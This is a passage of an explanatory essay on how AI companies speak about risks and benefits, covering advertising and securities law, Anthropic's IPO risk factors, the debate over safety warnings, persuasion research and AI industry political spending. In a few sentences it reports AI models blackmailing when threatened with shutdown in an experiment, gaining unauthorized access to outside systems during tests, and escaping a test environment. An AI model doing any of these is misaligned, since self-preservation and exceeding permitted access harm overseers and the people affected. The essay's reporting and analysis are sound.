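European Union law also prohibits advertisements that would mislead an average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise make. A company can break this law with true statements if the overall presentation is deceptive. The law allows obvious exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally, but authorities can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim. For violations that affect consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

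Britain has similar rules with a stronger regulator. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, expects advertisers to have documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It can't fine companies, but it can tell them to withdraw advertisements. Workado's 98% accuracy claim would have been a problem under any of these systems, but the slogan "the AI that just gets you" would have been allowed.

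### False claims to investors about using AI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has pursued companies for "AI washing", or claiming to use AI that they don't have. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not.

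In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its product removed the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with most orders. The company paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contractors were actually making by hand.

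All of these claims were about the present, so investigators could compare them with what the companies were doing. Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for future results, and the law allows more leeway for claims about the future.

### Forecasts and the Anthropic filing

Congress created a *safe harbor* for forecasts in 1995, because it feared that companies would stop making them if every miss led to a lawsuit. It protects a listed company against private suits over a forward-looking statement in either of two situations:

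- The company labeled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Several courts have protected such statements whatever the speaker privately believed.
- The investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

The safe harbor does not bind the SEC. It also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. At that point, investors have no history of public reports to compare with the company's forecasts. The exclusion applied to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October.

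The Securities Act of 1933 also lets buyers in a public offering sue the company over an important falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. If a court found such a falsehood and every buyer had sold at $60 before suing, they could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, less any part of the loss that Anthropic proved had another cause.

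A forecast in the filing still isn't unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. Courts can also dismiss a suit over a forecast that came with specific warnings, even when the safe harbor doesn't apply.

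Anthropic's wording fits these rules. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) quotes the company's statement that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" if managed well. Both "could" and the condition qualify the claim. When Anthropic wrote more confidently that AI would transform every sector of the economy, it began with "We believe". That second statement would be open to challenge if the company didn't believe it or had left out internal evidence that seriously undercut it.

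The rules also help explain why the warnings are so long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's filing contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's offering. Some of that length reflects unusual dangers, but lawyers also have good reason to add warnings, because each one may defeat a later lawsuit. So a long list of risks is weak evidence that a company is unusually honest.

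Courts have treated it as misleading for a company to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It also wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, rather than only that they could be.

Several of the risk factors concern public opinion. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that a serious incident at any leading AI company could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and a public backlash, so distrust could spread to companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic also listed opposition to data centers as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another warning that the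 company's stated values and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential politicians and might continue to do so.

Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). The worry is reasonable, because even a truthful warning can add to a company's legal risk. If a model causes harm, a plaintiff can cite an executive's warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. A plaintiff suing a company that knew just as much but kept quiet would have to find that proof in its internal documents.

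In a risk factor directly relevant to its public safety commitments, Anthropic warned that its models' abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors who lose money because this happens will have trouble claiming they weren't warned. The public, which heard the commitments in speeches and blog posts, is much less likely to have read the warning.

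### What the law leaves alone

Amodei's essay about the end of most disease offers nothing for sale. The US Constitution protects that kind of speech much more strongly than advertising, so a court would be very unlikely to punish him if the diseases persisted. The law is less clear when a company makes factual claims about itself outside an advertisement. In 2002 California's highest court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. If a company put a false test result for its own model into a visionary essay, that claim might not get the full protection given to the rest of the essay.

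Claims about society are also hard to challenge in court. "AI will make everyone richer" has no date, and no customer can show that a product failed to deliver it. Making a claim more precise can increase the legal risk. A company that says its software "transforms cancer care" is harder to sue than one that says it finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, although the second company has told people far more. A lawyer who considers only liability may remove the number, but it is better to keep the evidence on file and publish it.

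The law also gives much less protection to people who are harmed by AI but haven't bought anything. Chakravorti notes that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing describe harms in terms of what they might cost the company. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and didn't mention workers' loss of skills. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering harms to everyone else.

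Suppose a developer tells a town meeting that its planned data center won't raise electricity bills. If bills then go up, nearby residents may also have no legal claim, because they aren't the developer's customers or shareholders. The town can protect them better by putting the assurance in its agreement with the developer before approving the project, with a specific figure and a penalty if the developer breaks it.

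## Speaking about risks and benefits together

Anthropic told investors that plaintiffs might use its warnings about AI against it in court. Several people in the industry complain that such warnings turned the public against AI. If so, a company that wants support for its technology has a reason to say less about the risks, even if it believes they are real.

### Who blames the warnings

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in a letter to his readers, *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, that "hype about AI's danger has done real damage to trust in our field". He said much of this hype came from leading AI companies that wanted to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons.

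One of Ng's examples is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude turned to blackmail when threatened with a shutdown. He says that skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, and that a *60 Minutes* report left viewers thinking the blackmail had happened naturally. His complaint is mainly about journalists who leave out the conditions of an experiment. Anthropic could answer it by still publishing the result but stating the conditions in the first sentence of its account.

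In November 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, argued that philanthropists had manufactured the public's distrust by paying for a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI's "existential risk" to a small circle of donors. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Two months later at Davos, he called the pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" (Fortune, 2026).

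The comparison with China doesn't show that the donors' money caused the difference, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Part of the $1 billion also went to studying or reducing the risks rather than publicizing them. And if Sacks is right about who is responsible, companies wouldn't help much by going quiet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups that sponsor social media posts and run fellowships for influencers, which they can continue without Anthropic's help.

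In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos, to only a few organizations because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism hadn't helped. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million. Altman had signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

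### Warnings as a sales pitch

Like Altman in his joke, critics of the whole industry argue that a company calling its product dangerously powerful is also claiming that it is powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* compares this with the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, which suggested to advertisers that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, applies the argument to jobs. He thinks executives predicted a jobs apocalypse partly to dazzle Wall Street and partly to scare businesses into adopting AI before their competitors did.

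The argument works much better for some warnings than for others. "AI can do the work of half your junior staff" advertises the product to an employer, even though it threatens the staff. "AI might kill everyone" is a strange thing to tell a customer, and it gives governments a reason to restrict the product, though it might still attract investors, or engineers who want to work on something important.

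A profitable warning may still be true, and the speaker may believe it. Outside testers could partly check Altman's charge against Anthropic by comparing how well Mythos and models already on sale break into computer systems. If Mythos was no better, the warning was hype, but if it was much better, Anthropic had a good reason to restrict it, whatever the effect on sales.

### What the other side says

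Amodei replied that people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. People's fears offer some evidence for this. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the fears the billionaires talk about. Newcomer, a startup newsletter, reviewed 13 polls and found that the biggest fear "hands down" was losing jobs to AI. Cheerful speeches about AI seem to be unpopular too. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes a commencement address in Florida in which a real estate executive called AI "the next Industrial Revolution" and the crowd booed.

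But people may fear for their jobs because executives told them to. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* makes this connection, reporting a King's College London survey in which 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. However, the survey didn't measure where people got the idea. A translator who has lost clients to a chatbot could have got it from that experience.

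A second reply is that the distrust is older than AI. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* treats it as part of the longer "techlash" against large technology companies, which Tom Wheeler described in a 2023 book. Neither this version of the argument nor Amodei's explains the jump in concern in 2023.

The last reply doesn't depend on what caused the backlash. A company that talks about cures but not about a serious danger it knows of breaks its duty not to mislead. That duty covers risks the company has good reason to believe in, not every frightening speculation.

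Ng would probably accept this, since the same letter asks everyone in AI to "speak truthfully about both benefits and harms". But he disagrees with Amodei about how big the dangers are. Whether a company misleads people by warning of extinction or by leaving it out depends on whether extinction is a real possibility, as Amodei believes, or a fantasy, as Ng does. Research on how audiences react can't show who is right.

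### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. His warning on X drew 142 million views within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* reported that he was 27 and had been at Anthropic for only a few months, after about three years at OpenAI, and questioned whether such a junior employee should count as a whistleblower.

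Others had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, a more senior researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million views in two days. Lichtenberg offers two explanations. By September most Americans opposed data centers, so Coxon's warning reached people who were already angry. The warning may also have set off an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

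Coxon's colleagues give a better reason to take him seriously. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risk "scary as hell".

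This episode is hard to explain as marketing, since Coxon was accusing the company he had just left. It also suggests that a company can't decide for its employees that they will stay silent. If Anthropic had spent the year talking only about cures, Hubinger's estimate would have looked like something the company had hidden.

It is less clear that the warning changed public opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll published a month after Coxon resigned as in Pew's February survey. The two polls may have worded the question differently, which could hide a small shift, but there is no sign of a large one. Views on X also count each time a post appeared on a screen, and many of those views came from the same people.

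### A jobs forecast and its revision

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10% to 20%. He repeated the claim about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay. Axios reported that in April 2026 he was still warning of a "serious employment crisis".

Amodei sounded different on 5 May, when he talked about the *Jevons paradox* beside Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event on financial services. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that when steam engines needed less coal, Britain burned more of it, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes Amodei applying this idea to work. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "everyone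 does the 10% of the job", and that part grows until it fills the working day and each person produces ten times as much.

This sounds like the opposite of the forecast, but the two are compatible. The number of jobs in an occupation depends on how much work customers want and how much each worker produces. If each worker produces ten times as much, then:

- If customers want ten times as much work, every job survives.
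- If they want five times as much, half the jobs go.
- If they want twenty times as much, the number of jobs doubles.

So the May 2025 forecast and the May 2026 remark can come from the same model with different guesses about demand. Amodei didn't give a new guess. He said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that this could cause "big disruption", which is close to what he had been saying all along. A 22-year-old deciding whether to train as a paralegal would not know from this whether Amodei still expected half of those jobs to disappear.

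Ma noted that Altman had made a similar shift, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. Lichtenberg thought Amodei may have changed his position because of new evidence or the political damage from talking about a bloodbath. Another possibility is that his view never changed and he presented the half of it that suited his audience.

New evidence may have changed his mind, but he mentioned arguments by two economists, Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and no new data on employment. A good argument is a respectable reason to change your mind, but this explanation would be easier to believe if he had said that he had changed his. His audience is another plausible explanation, because banks are customers and finance events are a natural place to talk about growth. Self-interest is plausible too, but Krugman's version of it should make us a little uneasy. He attributes the frightening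 forecasts to the companies' need for money and the softer ones to their fear of a backlash. Since self-interest could explain either statement, we can't test his theory until it predicts something.

Altman's shift is weak evidence either way, because two rivals would change their messages together whether they shared an interest or were seeing similar data from their customers.

What Amodei told other audiences in the same weeks would be better evidence. If he reassured bankers but was gloomy with trade unions, the audience explains the change in his message. Anthropic's internal forecasts would help even more. If its economists had lowered their estimates before May, that would suggest he was responding to evidence. Independent economists could also check whether the same figures would lead them to make the same revision. If hiring of new graduates gets worse now that the share sale is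 over, people can watch whether he returns to his warning.

From what is public, I would guess that he changed his emphasis more than his view, since he never withdrew the forecast and his caveat about speed repeats the reason he gave for it. The original forecast has until May 2030 to come true, but the word "could" makes it hard to say what would prove it wrong.

### Does admitting a drawback persuade people?

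Communication researchers have compared one-sided and two-sided messages since the Second World War. A *two-sided message* states both the advantages and the drawbacks of what it recommends, and it is *refutational* if it also answers the drawbacks. A company that admits "Our software misses some tumors" would make its message refutational by adding "so a radiologist also reads every scan".

Daniel O'Keefe combined about a hundred such comparisons in a 1999 meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*. Two-sided messages that raised a drawback and rebutted it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of about 0.08. Those that left the drawback unanswered were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, at about −0.05. If half of all listeners were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the two-sided message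 persuaded roughly 54% of those who heard it, compared with 46% for the one-sided message.

Advertising was a partial exception. Admitting a drawback without answering it made an advertisement more credible and didn't make it noticeably less persuasive, perhaps because people expect advertisements to hide drawbacks. Martin Eisend's *Two-sided advertising* (2006), a later meta-analysis, also found gains in credibility and more favorable attitudes toward the brand. The results depended on how much negative information the advertisement included, how important it was, where it appeared and whether the company seemed to have volunteered it.

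An AI company's statements are partly advertising and partly argument about public policy, so it isn't obvious which result applies. In either case, the research gives little support to the fear that mentioning risks will wreck a company's case, or to the hope that candor will win people over.

Two-sided messages may have a bigger advantage when the audience will hear the other side anyway, as people who hear an AI company's case certainly will. In an experiment that Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published in 1953, students heard a broadcast arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to build atomic bombs in large numbers. Some heard only the arguments for this, while others also heard the arguments against it. Both versions worked about equally well at first. A week later, some of the students heard a broadcast for the opposite view. Among them, the one-sided version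 had almost no net effect left (2%), while the two-sided version kept most of its effect (61%). This is one old experiment on one topic, and it shows how to protect a belief whether or not the belief is true.

The critics' most obvious question, as Axios put it, is why companies are racing to build something they say could be a catastrophe. Anthropic usually answers that others will build powerful AI regardless, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. People may reject it, but a company that warns of catastrophe without offering that answer raises a drawback without responding to it.

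### Experiments on AI messages

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 97 Americans for their opinions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophes. Afterward, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, since the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. Their views about AI replacing human workers barely changed.

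This partly supports Ng and Baker, because it shows that a warning can make people more negative about AI. But the study took place in a single session averaging 38 minutes, so we don't know whether the effect lasted. The readers also saw only one side. In the same paper's main experiment, with 718 other participants, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. The researchers concluded that what a text says may matter more than its style.

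In a larger set of experiments, University of Zurich researchers showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the experiments had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and that reading about extinction did not make them less concerned about immediate harms.

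In a later letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng discussed another British study and accused organizations of surveying the public to find whatever messages would turn people against AI. He didn't name the study, but his description fits a trial by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements. The lab's director had raised money for the trial through Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which promised findings that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". So Ng is right about the purpose, but studying which harms move people doesn't mean inventing them, and companies test their own messages too.

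The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of 11 harms and then measured how willing they were to act. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which carries the lab's own account, reports that environmental damage ranked first and extinction last. On an index where the environment scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14, according to the LessWrong post. These scores rank the messages against one another and don't measure what share of readers acted. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger, rather than fear, was the emotion most strongly linked to action.

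Ng took the study as proof that the extinction argument had "largely failed". If it did, it is hard to see how it could also have done so much damage to AI's reputation. Ng could answer that a message may lower trust without leading anyone to sign a petition, and the results of Hou and colleagues suggest that this happens. But the people who do act, by blocking data centers, seem to be responding to water, noise and electricity bills.

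Good news about AI also influences people's views. Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans in 2025. Positive messages raised support for subsidizing AI technology and interest in appliances that use it, while negative ones raised support for regulation. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither sells AI, so a company can't infer from this result how people would react to the same message from its chief executive. In two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), support for AI also rose when people read about a scientific consensus.

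In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favor of safety rules appealed to men and women on both sides. It started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and then turned to future catastrophes. Dial tests measure what people like hearing, which may not be what changes their minds.

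None of these studies tests the choice that Baker and Amodei were arguing about. To test it, researchers would need to show people a real company's statement that gives only the benefits, gives both benefits and risks, or also answers the risks. They should ask about trust in the company as well as opinions of AI, and ask again a month later, after everyone has read a critic's reply.

### Why airlines are a poor guide

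Gioino draws on the history of airline advertising to argue that Amodei should learn from airlines. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, airline advertisements avoided mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. In the 1980s Pan Am broke this taboo by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the bombing made the industry give up the word "safe" for good.

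Pan Am, however, was reassuring people rather than warning them, and a disaster then proved the reassurance wrong. Its case shows the risk of overpromising, which applies to an AI company that advertises how safe its models are but not to one that says they may be dangerous.

Airlines can also say little about their safety because other people provide the information. Governments certify aircraft, independent investigators publish reports on crashes, and anyone can look up how many passengers died last year. Outsiders can't check an AI model's safety in these ways if only its maker has tested it.

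The comparison with airlines is weakest on what the makers believe about the risks. Airline executives don't mention crashes in advertisements because they think crashes are very unlikely, and the safety record supports them. If an airline's head of engineering said there was a 10% chance that its next aircraft would kill everyone on board and everyone on the ground, nobody would advise the airline to respond with more appealing advertisements. Gioino may well be right that tombstones, which appeared in one of Anthropic's advertisements, don't belong in advertising. The company could leave them out and still describe the risks wherever people are deciding whether to buy, regulate or live next to its technology.

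### Rewriting a one-sided statement

Suppose a company sells software that drafts contracts, and its website says:

> Our AI frees your lawyers from routine paperwork so they can focus on the work that matters.

The company has tested the software at 12 law firms. The time needed to draft a standard contract fell from five hours to two, with about as many errors as before. In the following year, four of the firms hired fewer trainees. (All of these numbers are invented.) A two-sided version could say:

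> In our own test at 12 law firms, lawyers using our software drafted a standard contract in two hours instead of five and made about as many errors as before. Trainees often learn by drafting these contracts, and four of the firms hired fewer trainees the next year. We don't know how much of that was because of us. To keep the same people busy, a firm would need two and a half times as many contracts, and we don't expect most firms to find that many. Our training mode lets trainees write the first draft and then shows them what they missed.

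The company volunteers a drawback that readers would care about. If it had written "of course, every new technology brings challenges", the statement would be two-sided in form only. The training mode addresses the risk that trainees might stop learning. It does nothing for people who never get hired, and the company doesn't claim that it does. Going by O'Keefe's results, the company may lose a few customers by leaving that part unanswered.

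Cheaper contracts will probably create more demand for lawyers, and the marketing department might prefer to say so. But readers would take this to mean that the jobs are safe, which would require demand to grow by 150%.

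## Campaigning for AI, and the political reaction

AI companies that want to build data centers and influence AI law need support from officials and voters as well as customers. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to allied political groups ahead of the November midterm elections.

### Who pays for which message

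*Brand advertising* promotes a company under its own name. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, in February 2025, reportedly cost about $14 million and presented ChatGPT as the latest in a line of inventions that began with fire. A year later, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements promised to keep advertising out of Claude, when OpenAI was about to add it to ChatGPT. Viewers could see which company was paying and could discount the message.

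*Issue advertising* argues about policy without asking for anyone's vote, and its backers can be much harder to identify. One large sponsor, Build American AI, is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a *super PAC*. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) pointed out that Build American AI is a nonprofit and doesn't have to name its donors.

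Newsio (2025) reported that the group's first big campaign, in November 2025, spent $10 million promoting a national AI law that would override state laws. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by the following August the group had about $50 million in cash and was starting to campaign for data centers. Donnelly and Takver (2026), in *Pro-AI Data Center Group Spending At Least $2.54M on TV Ads*, found ad orders of at least $2.5 million in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. One Ohio advertisement credited data centers with over 95,000 jobs in the state and said the future "won't be built by politicians or special interests". If viewers had known that the sponsor was itself a special interest, they might have asked how many of those jobs were permanent.

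Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter, on online advertisements asking people to help "beat China" by giving their contact details. The supporters are probably real people, but filling in a form takes much less conviction than spending an evening at a zoning hearing. A separate nonprofit, the Innovation Council, announced a $100 million campaign for President Trump's AI agenda and does not plan to name its donors either, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.

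Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI, had raised about $126 million by late October 2026. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Voters can look up who funds the super PAC, but they can't always find out where the money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding that the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules.

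The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million as of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) has given that arm $40 million on the condition that none of it goes toward electing or defeating a candidate. The donation can still make room for election spending, because such a nonprofit normally has to keep political activity below half of its spending, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it may spend almost another $40 million from other donors on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although Anthropic was its only disclosed donor when Transformer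 looked.

Companies have also made offers directly to towns. In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover what its data centers cost the grid, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* describes similar offers across the industry, along with millions of dollars for retraining workers. Residents can easily see who is making these offers, but they have more trouble finding out the terms, because developers have often had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements.

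### What the money achieved

Of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 won their primaries, but a group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its advertisements do nothing. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

The most expensive fight was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, supported much the same policy. Lasher had also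 campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans that either AI network supported also lost. Across the whole election, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, more than a quarter of it on Bores's race.

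By then some donors had lost their enthusiasm. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), employees had objected to the donation, and another major donor, Ron Conway, regretted giving at all. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

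He may be right, but the election results are poor evidence for it. Democrats won control of Congress, so a Republican backed by AI money might have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped the Democrats. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. Any votes the advertisements won may have been too few to change the outcome.

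Political scientists would have predicted that political advertising would have small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched political advertisements, mostly about the 2016 presidential candidates. On average, an advertisement shifted people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point, and the sponsor made little difference. But people already knew a lot about those candidates, so advertising could have a larger effect on a local measure that voters have barely heard of.

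The local measures went even worse for the industry. On 3 November voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Data centers lost all 21 of the Ohio votes after Build American AI had advertised there for six weeks. In five of the Ohio towns, the restrictions won by more than 70%. The advertisements clearly didn't win over most voters, though they might have narrowed the margins. A researcher could check by comparing results in neighboring Ohio towns that receive different television stations, since residents of some towns would have seen many more of the advertisements than others.

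### Why the speaker matters

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read identical articles attributed to different sources. Some were told that an article about nuclear submarines was by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, a net of about 23% of readers moved toward the article's position when its source was trustworthy, compared with about 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument better than who had made it. Later studies found that the difference fades only under some conditions, and an AI company can't rely on that happening, because its critics will keep reminding people who made the argument.

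A distrusted speaker can still be persuasive by arguing against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read a convicted criminal's opinions about the courts. He persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. An AI company that supports a costly rule for itself might benefit similarly. It won't if listeners believe the company is pursuing regulatory capture, because they will then think the rule serves its interests.

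People also notice when someone is trying to persuade them. The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright (1994) proposed that consumers learn over a lifetime how advertisers work, and that they reinterpret a message once they notice a tactic in it. A viewer who sees a local electrician in an advertisement as a neighbor may see him differently after learning that a developer's allies chose him. This gives sponsors a reason to stay in the background. In an experiment by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015), advertisements from unfamiliar groups worked better than the same kind of message from a candidate, but naming the groups' donors removed much of the advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that television advertisements and fliers paid for by the AI and cryptocurrency industries in the Illinois primaries of March 2026 seldom mentioned those industries.

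Suppose four speakers make the same claim, that a new program saves hospital nurses an hour per shift without harming patients:

| Speaker | What the speaker is placed to know | Why listeners might discount it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that sells it | Results from every hospital that uses it | It earns money from each sale. |
| A doctor who works with it | What happens on one ward | One ward may be unusual, and the company may be paying the doctor. |
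| A nurses' union | What managers do with the hour saved | Few listeners would, since a union has reason to fear job cuts. |
| An independent institute | How hospitals with the program compare with hospitals without it | It may rely on the company for data or money. |

An endorsement is stronger evidence the less readily the speaker would have given it to a bad product. In an invented example, 100 of 200 such programs work. The companies praise 95 of the working programs and 80 of the others, so a program praised by its maker has a 54% chance of working (95 out of 175), up from 50% before the praise. The union endorses 40 of the working programs and 5 of the others, so a program it endorses has an 89% chance of working (40 out of 45).

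A union's endorsement is valuable to a company only as long as the union can refuse to give it. If the company pays for the endorsement and the union starts approving nearly everything, listeners should give its praise no more weight than the company's own. This is the best argument for disclosing payments to doctors, unions and institutes, because without disclosure listeners can't tell whether to treat an endorsement as independent or as the company's own praise.

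Data centers have few independent defenders. According to the newsletter Gradient Flow, environmentalists defend solar farms and workers defend car plants, while data centers rely mostly on utilities, developers and AI companies. When these groups promise to cover grid costs or treat wastewater, residents often say they don't believe them.

### From a town meeting to state policy

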